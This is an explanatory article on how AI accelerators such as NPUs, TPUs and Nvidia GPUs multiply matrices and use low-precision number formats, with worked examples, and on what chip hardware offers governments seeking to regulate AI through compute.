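# Neural processing units and low-precision AI accelerators, and what they offer compute governance

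## What AI accelerators are and why governments look at them

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built mainly to run neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. Nearly all the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices, and engineers design accelerators to do this quickly, with short and imprecise numbers. Some accelerators are a small part of a phone's processor, while others are installed in data centres by the tens of thousands. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. A field of policy research called compute governance studies how governments could use access to computing hardware, or information about it, to regulate AI.

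### Why neural networks come down to matrix multiplication

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, a layer at a time. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Output number i of a layer is

y_i = f(w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_in·x_n)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is the function. The weights of all the units, written in rows one under another, form a matrix, and computing the layer means multiplying that matrix by the column of inputs.

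In *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs*, Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues (2012) trained a small network to replace a routine that finds edges in photographs. The network takes the brightness values of nine neighbouring pixels, passes them through a middle layer of eight units and returns one number, the strength of the edge. It does 9 × 8 = 72 multiplications in the middle layer and 8 in the last, 80 in total, and adds each product to a running sum. Engineers call one multiplication plus its addition a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and count it as two operations. One patch of pixels therefore takes 160 operations, and a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, with one patch per pixel, takes about 42 million.

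Large language models repeat this arithmetic with billions or trillions of weights, performing roughly one multiply-accumulate per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word). They usually process many tokens at once, which turns the column of inputs into a second matrix. Other steps, including the function f, account for a small share of the operations.

Inference is running a finished network. Training is the process of finding its weights, and it includes a good deal of inference. A program runs an example through the network (the forward pass), measures how far the output is from the desired one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every weight slightly. The backward pass takes about two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times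 as much arithmetic as inference on the same data. To train a large language model, the program repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

One training run takes far more computing than one inference. Yet most AI computing goes to inference because so many people use the finished models, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They cite Google's estimate that inference used 60% of its machine learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. Both figures come from the companies themselves and are now rather old.

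Training and inference also place different demands on a chip, so Google made a separate chip for each in its newest generation. In *Our eighth generation TPUs* (April 2026), Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that the training chip, TPU 8t, has more computing throughput, while the inference chip, TPU 8i, has more memory bandwidth, so it can fetch data faster and answer users sooner. Each chip can also do the other's job, but less efficiently, so knowing which one a company bought gives a regulator only a hint about what it will be used for.

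### NPUs, data-centre accelerators and GPUs

Three kinds of hardware contain matrix engines, the circuits that multiply matrices. In phones and laptops, the matrix engine is part of a neural processing unit (NPU), a small, low-power section of the main processor that runs modest trained models for tasks such as sorting photographs or transcribing speech. In data centres, matrix engines form the core of stand-alone accelerators, chips designed almost solely for multiplying matrices, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The third kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for drawing images and still contains thousands of more general arithmetic units. Nvidia calls the matrix engines in its GPUs tensor cores.

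Phone and laptop makers use the term NPU for a small block in their processors, but Huawei also uses it for its Ascend data-centre chips, and some reference works apply it to every accelerator, including tensor cores. From here on, NPU means only the accelerator inside a phone, laptop or similar device, and AI accelerator is the umbrella term. The distinction matters for policy because Sastry and colleagues expect phone chips to do a lot of inference but think they are unsuited to training or running the most powerful models, which need many chips joined by fast links.

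Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, with enough success to start the current era of AI. In an early use of the term NPU, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied it to a small circuit beside an ordinary processor core that sped up ordinary programs. A programmer marked a function that could tolerate slightly wrong answers. The compiler recorded the function's inputs and outputs, trained a small network to imitate it, and replaced the function with a call to the NPU. In their tests, programs ran 2.3 times faster on average and used about a third of the energy, with a loss of quality of at most 9.6%. Industry kept the name but mostly dropped the idea of replacing ordinary functions with neural networks. Later accelerators run programs that are neural networks to begin with, though they still exploit the same tolerance for imprecision.

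Google began using its first TPU in 2015. It designed the chip for its own needs, including voice recognition and translation (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The chip could run trained networks but not train them. In 2017 Apple built its Neural Engine, an NPU, into the iPhone X, and Nvidia added tensor cores to its V100 data-centre GPU.

Nvidia dominated the data-centre business in late 2026. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in a single quarter, including $20 billion from Vera Rubin, its newest platform (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, holds 72 GPUs. On 1 December Nvidia said that it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which 박 (2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*) converts to 72,000 GPUs. AMD sells competing GPUs under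 the name Instinct, and Huawei sells Ascend chips, mainly in China.

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, was generally available in mid-November 2026, when Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". At its re:Invent conference on 1 December, Amazon unveiled Trainium3SR, a version of its current chip for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座*). Amazon is still buying from its rival Nvidia, and its cloud chief announced plans at the conference to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

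### The case for governing AI through its hardware

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest statement of the argument for compute governance. They start from the claim that AI capabilities depend heavily on computing power. Models have improved predictably as developers used more computing power to train them, and the amount used for notable systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them. Sastry and colleagues then name four properties that make hardware easier to govern.

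Large concentrations of AI chips are detectable. A cluster (a group of chips wired to work as one system) of 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the leading model of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building around it needs permits, a grid connection and a lot of land. Sastry and colleagues caution that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so finding the building does not reveal the model inside it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that new methods of training across many sites, which need less communication between chips, could make the chips harder to detect, though they think export controls would stay relevant. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats frontier-scale data centres as too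 big to hide and tests how far the wider assumption of detectability holds.

Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one person's work is unavailable for another's. A published algorithm has neither property, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Chips become harder to control after they are sold. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on being able to check who ends up with a chip, notice diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud, but that the controls themselves don't provide these abilities. Vahdat writes that Google has nearly 100 TPU customers and now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres. A company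 has much less control over chips it has handed over than over chips it rents out, because it can cut off a renter's access.

The word "quantifiable" covers two claims. Sastry and colleagues mean mainly that officials can count chips and measure their specifications, such as operations per second, memory and the speed of the links between them. In Ansari's summary of the literature, the total number of operations serves as a proxy for an AI system's capability. This is a much stronger claim, and most of the later evidence concerns it. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in between about seven months and two years. Models can also gain capability after training, by reasoning for longer or by making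 many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that limits on training compute therefore remain useful as a first screen but cannot be the only basis for regulation.

The last property is that few firms make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that this production relies on. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%. Since then Google and Amazon have expanded their own chip lines, which affects concentration in design more than in manufacturing. Ansari judges that the period in which governments can use the concentration in manufacturing is getting shorter.

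### Rules about chips and rules about training runs

The two senses of "quantifiable" correspond to two kinds of law. One kind regulates chips by a rate, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued rules of this kind in October 2022 and revised them in October 2023. They restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and identify those chips by performance thresholds, chiefly a score called total processing performance. The seller must comply before shipment, and an official can check compliance from the chip's specifications without knowing the buyer's plans.

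Rules about training runs are based on the total amount of computation used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

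That order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal links. A cluster right at that limit, running at its peak rate throughout, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform the operations that made a model reportable. Real training never sustains the peak rate, so it would take longer.

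The size of a cluster gives an official some idea of which models its owner could train, and how soon. To learn which models the owner has actually trained, governments depend on the developers' own figures. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check reported training compute or confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

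## How a chip multiplies matrices

An ordinary processor, or CPU, can multiply matrices, but it spends most of the energy on steps other than the multiplication itself. For each multiply-accumulate, a simple CPU core fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it to select the right circuit. It then reads two numbers and the running sum from registers (tiny stores next to the arithmetic circuits), multiplies the numbers, adds the product to the sum and writes the new sum back. The next instruction it fetches in a matrix multiplication is usually similar to the last.

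Nvidia gave figures for this overhead in *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers. On an older manufacturing process, fetching and decoding one GPU instruction and fetching its numbers took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiply-accumulate on 16-bit numbers took 1.5, less than 5% of the total energy. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same 30 picojoules of overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the total. CPUs usually have higher overhead than GPUs because they also use energy to predict which instruction comes next and to reorder instructions.

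Nvidia estimates that these larger instructions made its chips about 12.5 times faster at inference between 2012 and 2023, while finer manufacturing made them only about 2.5 times faster. Matrix engines go further, with single instructions that can start thousands or even millions of multiply-accumulates. In some designs, wires carry numbers directly from one multiplier to the next, which avoids most memory accesses.

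### A systolic array, tick by tick

The matrix engine in Google's TPUs is a systolic array, a grid of identical cells, each with one multiplier and one adder. The name dates from the late 1970s and likens the chip's clock to a heartbeat that pumps data through the grid. Each cell holds one weight. At each tick, a cell takes an input from the left and a partial sum from above, multiplies the input by its weight and adds the product to the sum. It then passes the new sum down and the unchanged input to the right.

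Take this multiplication, in which a semicolon marks the end of a row:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

Each row of the first matrix is one example with two input numbers, and each column of the second holds the weights of one unit. The first result is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The chip first loads the weights 5 and 6 into the top two cells and 7 and 8 into the bottom two. The first number of each example (1, then 3) enters the top row. The second number (2, then 4) enters the bottom row one tick later, so that it meets the partial sum for the same example coming down from the top row. Finished results are in bold.

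| Tick | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

At tick 1, the top-left cell multiplies the input 1 by 5, then sends the product, 5, down and the 1 to the right. At tick 2, the bottom-left cell multiplies the input 2 by 7 and adds the 5 from above to get 19. In the same tick, the top-right cell multiplies the 1 by 6, and the top-left cell starts on the second example. The other three results come out over the next two ticks.

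The cells need no instructions or addresses, because each cell's position and the timing determine which numbers meet there. The chip reads each input from memory only once and uses it twice, once per column. In a grid 256 columns wide, it would use each input 256 times. With only two examples, the cells in this small array are idle half the time. With 100 examples, the work would take 102 ticks, and the cells would be busy for 98% of them.

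### Google's first TPU

Google's first TPU had 65,536 such cells. The project began in 2013, when engineers projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force the company to double its data centres. They designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) recount in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Its clock ticked 700 million times a second, which gives the peak rate:

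256 × 256 cells × 2 operations × 700 million ticks per second ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Engineers write this as 92 TOPS (trillions of operations per second). The figure applies to 8-bit whole numbers, which need much smaller circuits than the numbers GPUs used at the time. With 16-bit inputs and weights, the chip ran at a quarter of that speed.

A single 12-byte instruction multiplied a batch of inputs by a 256-by-256 block of weights. For a batch of 200 inputs, that is 13 million multiply-accumulates. The array took up about a quarter of the chip, a memory for intermediate results nearly a third, and the control circuits only 2%. The designers left out caches, branch prediction and most of the other machinery that speeds up ordinary programs on a CPU. The chip couldn't fetch its own instructions, so the server's CPU sent them.

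Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same period, using six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. On one image network it was 71 times as fast as the CPU, but on one recurrent network, a type then common in speech recognition and translation, it was only 1.2 times as fast as the CPU and no faster than the GPU. Counting the power used by the whole server, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

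These are Google's measurements of its own chip on its own programs, and some of the advantage had little to do with the array. The CPU ran almost everything in floating point. When the engineers converted one network to 8-bit numbers, the CPU ran it about 3.5 times faster, and they estimate that a similar gain on all six networks would have cut the TPU's lead in work per watt by the same factor. Google also required quick answers. On one heavily used network, a 7-millisecond response limit held the GPU to 37% of its best rate, because GPUs work most efficiently on large batches, which would have kept users waiting. The TPU reached 80% of its best rate within the same limit.

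A larger array can also take longer to process some matrices. One of the six networks used matrices of 600 by 600 weights, which the chip had to cut into nine blocks of 256 by 256, leaving about 39% of the cells without a useful weight. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that an array of 512 by 512 would have needed only four blocks, but each would have taken four times as long, so the total time would have risen from 18 to 32 microseconds.

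### Tensor cores in a GPU and the matrix engine in an NPU

Nvidia's GPUs use many small matrix engines instead of one large one. A GPU consists of dozens or hundreds of programmable cores called streaming multiprocessors. In recent data-centre models, each has its own registers, a scheduler, general arithmetic units and four matrix engines called tensor cores. A program cuts the large matrices into tiles and distributes them among the multiprocessors. Inside a multiprocessor, 32 threads (parallel strands of the program) together issue one instruction that multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a third. In an example from Modal's *GPU Glossary*, the instruction performs 2,048 multiply-accumulates, or 64 per thread. The program repeats it with new tiles until the sums are complete.

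With one instruction on a batch of 200, the first TPU did 6,400 times as many multiply-accumulates as a GPU does with one matrix instruction. A GPU therefore has to fetch and schedule far more instructions for the same multiplication, and move more numbers in and out of its registers. But its program can use the general arithmetic units beside the tensor cores for other work between any two matrix instructions. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes the same trade-off in terms of scheduling. GPU hardware assigns work to thousands of small cores while the program runs. On a TPU, a compiler plans the work of a few very large matrix units in advance, which is efficient when the work is predictable.

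The tensor cores themselves are hardly more flexible than a systolic array. Programmers use them through Nvidia's software libraries or by writing low-level code, as Hanindhito and John (2024) explain in *Accelerating ML Workloads using GPU Tensor Cores*. Sung, Hur and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAD MAcce* that programs whose algorithms aren't based on matrix multiplication have trouble using matrix units. These units therefore often sit idle even when the rest of the GPU is short of computing power.

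The battery is the limit in a wearable or a phone. Coral NPU, an open design that Google published in 2025 for very small devices, combines a simple programmable core, a unit for operations on lists of numbers and a matrix engine for 8-bit numbers. The engine works by outer products. At each step it multiplies every number in a column of the first matrix by every number in a row of the second, and adds each product to a sum that stays in place. For the matrices above, the first step combines the column 1, 3 with the row 5, 6 and gives [5 6; 15 18]. The second combines 2, 4 with 7, 8 and adds [14 16; 28 32], which completes the result.

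Google's target for the design is about 512 billion operations per second, less than 1% of the first TPU's rate, on a few milliwatts. If the matrix engine can't perform a step in a model, one of the other two units does it, usually more slowly.

### Memory, links and the reuse of data

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulates but involves only 2n² input numbers, so each number is used n times. With n = 4,096, a chip that went to main memory for every multiplication would fetch each number 4,096 times and use nearly all its time and energy on fetching. Designers therefore give a chip several layers of memory, and a well-written program copies a block of numbers into the inner layers once and uses it as often as possible before replacing it.

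Registers are the innermost layer and hold the numbers in use. On-chip memory is the next layer out, with megabytes of fast storage on the same silicon as the multipliers. In a CPU or GPU, much of this memory is cache, where the hardware controls what is kept, while on a TPU the software controls it. Jouppi and colleagues chose a systolic array because reading even on-chip memory, when it is large, takes much more power than the arithmetic does.

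The next layer in a data-centre accelerator is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack thin memory chips and place the stacks beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between them. Ordinary memory modules sit further away and have far fewer wires. HBM holds hundreds of gigabytes, enough for all or much of a large model's weights. The first TPU had 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory that delivered 34 gigabytes per second, and the processor spent much of its time waiting for data from that memory when running four of the six networks in Google's test. TPU 8t, one of Google's eighth-generation chips, reads its HBM 192 times as fast.

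The multipliers have sped up almost as much. For every 4-bit weight that TPU 8t can fetch from HBM, it can perform nearly 500 multiply-accumulates, so it must use each weight about 500 times to keep its multipliers busy. This is easy in training, because the chip applies the same weights to thousands of tokens at once. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time and uses each weight only once per token, so operators process many users' requests together, as Google did with its batches of 200.

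Large models also need links between chips. A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, more than the 288 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's newest GPU, so the program divides the matrices among several chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips exchange partial results before the next layer can start.

Chips can be connected in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip links to its six neighbours and the links at each edge wrap round to the opposite side, forming rings. This suits training, when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but messages to distant chips have to pass through many others. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) calculates the longest route for 1,024 chips in a grid of 8 by 8 by 16. It goes halfway round a ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Many recent models consist of specialised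 parts called experts, and any token may need an expert on any chip, so each extra hop slows the answer.

### A current TPU and a current Nvidia GPU

The two TPUs that Google presented in April 2026 show how these choices depend on the job. TPU 8t, for training, uses the torus and links 9,600 chips in one group. TPU 8i, for inference, uses a layout called Boardfly, whose additional direct links between distant chips cut the longest route among 1,024 chips from 16 hops to seven. TPU 8i also has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, compared with 128 in TPU 8t, so it can keep more of a long conversation close to the multipliers. TPU 8i Max, which Vahdat announced in November, will double the computing power, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i, according to Google Cloud.

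Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i are still built around large matrix units, but Google has added circuits for work that these units do badly. TPU 8t has a unit that looks up scattered entries in large tables, and TPU 8i has one that combines partial results from different cores.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU combines two pieces of silicon in one package, each about as large as the manufacturing machines can print. Together they contain 224 streaming multiprocessors and 896 tensor cores, according to Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (July 2026). Rubin's tensor cores process twice as much of each sum per step as those of Blackwell, the previous generation. This brings Nvidia's design somewhat closer to Google's larger units, though a programmable core still controls the tensor cores.

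| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate at 4 bits (quadrillion operations per second) | 12.6 | 10.1 | 35 |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 6.5 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| Chips in one directly linked group | 9,600 | up to 1,152 | 72 |

The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion operations per second for the same GPU, but that number includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A single Rubin is clearly more powerful than a single TPU, but the table leaves out price and power, and Google relies more on joining large numbers of chips.

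Rubin's connections are much slower over longer distances. The GPU reads its own HBM at 19.2 TB/s, exchanges data with the other 71 GPUs in its rack at 3 TB/s, and exchanges data with other racks at 0.45 TB/s. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest data traffic inside one rack.

These figures are lower than those Nvidia published in July, which were up to 22 terabytes per second for the memory and 3.6 for the links. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported on 31 October that the company had quietly edited its specifications. The July figures overstate the bandwidth by 15 to 20%.

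### What specialisation gives up

A chip designed for a single calculation can be far more efficient than a programmable one. Lecture slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing, give the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A chip with fixed circuits for this task needs about a thousandth of the silicon area and a hundredth of the power to match a CPU core's performance. GPU cores, which remain programmable, deliver only five to seven times the performance of CPU cores per unit of area.

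AI accelerators can run many kinds of neural network, because almost all of them use matrix multiplication. Google could use its first TPU for image recognition, translation and the Go program AlphaGo. The chip was designed between 2013 and 2015 and still suited the networks of 2017. AI accelerators have few uses outside AI. A program that branches unpredictably, jumps around in memory or needs 64-bit precision gains little from a TPU, and a TPU has no circuits for drawing video game graphics.

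GPUs have stayed more versatile. Gaming cards draw images and run neural networks on the same chip, and laboratories use data-centre GPUs to simulate weather, molecules and nuclear reactions. But Nvidia now focuses mostly on AI. Many simulations need 64-bit precision, at which its Rubin GPU peaks at 33 trillion operations per second, about a thousandth of its 4-bit rate. In November 2026 Nvidia announced a separate Rubin GPU for scientific simulation, due by 2028, with more than 50,000 general arithmetic units (Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*).

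A large order of TPUs is strong evidence that the buyer plans to use them for AI. A large order of Rubin GPUs probably means the same, but the buyer could also be a weather service or a physics laboratory, and a rule restricting the chip would affect those buyers too.

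## Low-precision numbers: what they save and what they cost

AI chips run fastest on low-precision numbers, which need smaller circuits and less memory. But low-precision numbers are crude approximations, and if the rounding errors grow too large, a network learns less from its training data or answers less accurately.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits choose a power of two, and the remaining bits, called the fraction or mantissa, hold the digits. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, give the decoding rule:

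value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a constant that allows for negative powers. The leading 1 is not stored, because the first significant digit of a binary number is always 1. The leading 1 and the fraction together form the significand, so a format with 7 fraction bits has an 8-bit significand. If the exponent bits are all zero, the leading digit becomes 0 and the power becomes 1 − bias, which lets the format represent zero and a few very small values.

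The 4-bit format FP4 is short enough to write out in full. Engineers also call it E2M1, because it has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, and its bias is 1. In the code 0 10 1, the sign is positive, the exponent is 2 and the significand is 1.1 in binary, or 1.5 in decimal. The value is therefore 1.5 × 2^(2−1) = 3. FP4 has only seven positive values:

0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

Seven negative values mirror them, and the other two of the 16 codes both mean zero.

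| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Next value after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^−45 | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9.2 × 10^−41 | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10^−5 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 1.125 |
| INT8 | none | none | 127 | 1 | 2 |
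| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between the exponent, which sets the range, and the mantissa, which sets the precision. Google designed BF16 for its TPUs after finding that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa (Wang and Kanwar 2019, *BFloat16*). BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 but a shorter mantissa, so it is less precise. (TPUs treat BF16 values smaller in magnitude than about 10^−38 as zero.) The two FP8 formats also trade range against precision. Engineers have typically used E4M3, the more precise one, for weights and the values passed between layers. They have used E5M2, which has the wider range, for the error signals in the backward pass because those vary more in size.

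INT8 represents evenly spaced whole numbers, so it suits values of similar size. Floating-point formats space their values more closely near zero and can still represent large ones.

### Why short numbers are cheap

Multiplying two n-digit binary numbers on paper involves writing down n rows of n digits and adding them up. A hardware multiplier works in much the same way, so it needs roughly n² gates and adders. *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) notes that both the area and the power of integer multipliers follow this rule. In a floating-point multiplier, n is the length of the significand. WikiChip, an online reference on chips, gives 24² = 576 for FP32, 11² = 121 for FP16 and 8² = 64 for BF16. Wang and Kanwar of Google report similar ratios, with a BF16 multiplier about half the size of an FP16 multiplier and an eighth the size of an FP32 one. By the same rule, the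 figure is 16 for E4M3 and only 4 for FP4.

The square rule covers only the part of the circuit that multiplies significands. The chip must also add the exponents, line up the products and add them to a running sum, and the circuits for these steps shrink more slowly. In the designs that *Jack Unit* (2025) examines, the significand multiplier takes up 73% of the area of a BF16 multiplier but 54% of an FP8 one. Chen and colleagues modelled complete matrix engines running at equal speed and estimated that a 4-bit floating-point engine needs 54% of the area and 55% of the energy of an 8-bit one. Halving the length therefore saves about half, rather than the three quarters the square rule would suggest.

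Hardware measurements also show that lower precision saves energy. Vivienne Sze, who designs energy-efficient chips at MIT, cites measurements that Mark Horowitz presented in 2014. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers took 3.7 picojoules, two 16-bit ones 1.1, and two 8-bit whole numbers 0.2. *RaPiD* (2021), by Venkataramani, Srinivasan and colleagues, describes an experimental IBM chip that at its peak performed 1.8 trillion operations per second per watt in FP16, 3.5 trillion in FP8 and 16.5 trillion with 4-bit whole numbers. The gain from FP8 to 4-bit is so large partly because the 4-bit mode used separate, simpler integer circuits. The chip averaged 7 trillion when running real networks at 4 bits.

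Fewer bits also mean less data to move. In Horowitz's measurements, reading 32 bits from main memory took 640 picojoules, as much energy as 173 multiplications of 32-bit numbers. The same read can deliver one FP32 number or eight FP4 numbers. Smaller formats also let a model fit on fewer chips. A model with 550 billion weights takes up 1,100 gigabytes in BF16 and about 310 in one of the 4-bit formats described below.

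Chip makers use these savings to increase speed. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 performs 8-bit multiplication at twice the BF16 rate and 4-bit multiplication at four times. The US export-control score multiplies rate by bit length, so it is the same at all three precisions. On the later GB300, the 4-bit rate is six times the BF16 rate.

### Block scaling, with a worked example

FP4's largest value is only 12 times its smallest positive one, while the numbers in a neural network can differ by factors of thousands. Programs therefore divide the numbers by a scale factor before rounding them and multiply by it afterwards. A single factor for a whole matrix works badly, because one unusually large number, an outlier, requires a large factor, which makes most of the other numbers round to zero. Block scaling reduces this problem by giving each short run of numbers its own factor.

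Two 4-bit formats do this. MXFP4, a standard from the Open Compute Project (an industry group for shared hardware designs), has blocks of 32 numbers, and each block's factor must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and stores the factor as an E4M3 number, which can take values between the powers of two. Converting a block takes four steps:

1. Find the largest absolute value in the block.
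2. Divide it by 6, the largest FP4 value, to get the ideal scale factor.
3. Round the factor to one the format can store. For MXFP4, Nvidia rounds up to the next power of two. For NVFP4, it rounds to the nearest E4M3 value.
4. Divide every number in the block by the rounded factor, and round each result to the nearest FP4 value.

For a block of just four numbers (3.3, −1.2, 0.6 and 0.2), the ideal factor is 3.3 ÷ 6 = 0.55. MXFP4 has to use 1, while NVFP4 can use 0.5625. With MXFP4, 3.3 ÷ 1 rounds to 3, so the chip recovers 3 × 1 = 3. With NVFP4, 3.3 ÷ 0.5625 is about 5.87, which rounds to 6, so the chip recovers 6 × 0.5625 = 3.375.

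| Original | MXFP4 code | Recovered | Error | NVFP4 code | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 6 | 3.375 | 0.075 |
| −1.2 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 | −1.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.0375 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28125 | 0.08125 |

The average error is 0.2 with MXFP4 and 0.067 with NVFP4. This block is close to the worst case for MXFP4, because the largest number is just above 3 and the codes 4 and 6 go unused. If the largest number were 5.9, both formats would use a factor of 1 and give identical results. If it were 60, the other three numbers would round to zero in either format. Smaller blocks help because an outlier affects fewer other numbers.

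NVFP4 needs one more factor because its block factors are stored in E4M3, which can't exceed 448. The program first multiplies the whole matrix by a 32-bit number that brings its largest value to 6 × 448 = 2,688. The example assumes this number is 1. Counting the block factors, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

The chip can multiply the numbers without converting them back first. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, the tensor cores multiply the 4-bit codes, add up the products for each pair of blocks, and then multiply that sum by the two blocks' factors.

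Block scaling also weakens the case for floating point. Chen and colleagues converted 12 trained language models to several block formats and measured how far the output moved from that of the BF16 version. At 8 bits, integer formats stayed closer to the BF16 output than floating point on all 12 models, and the integer engine used 37% less energy in their hardware model. At 4 bits, floating point was closer on all 12, though a mathematical transformation that spreads out outliers reversed this result for blocks of 16. Nvidia nevertheless built Blackwell around floating-point formats.

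### Why sums need more bits

A matrix engine may multiply 4-bit numbers, but it adds up the products in a longer format, usually FP32, because small additions would otherwise be lost to rounding. Suppose a chip adds 1 to a running sum 4,096 times. In BF16 the sum reaches 256 and stays there, because above 256 the format holds only every second whole number, and 257 rounds back to 256. In FP32 the sum doesn't get stuck until nearly 17 million.

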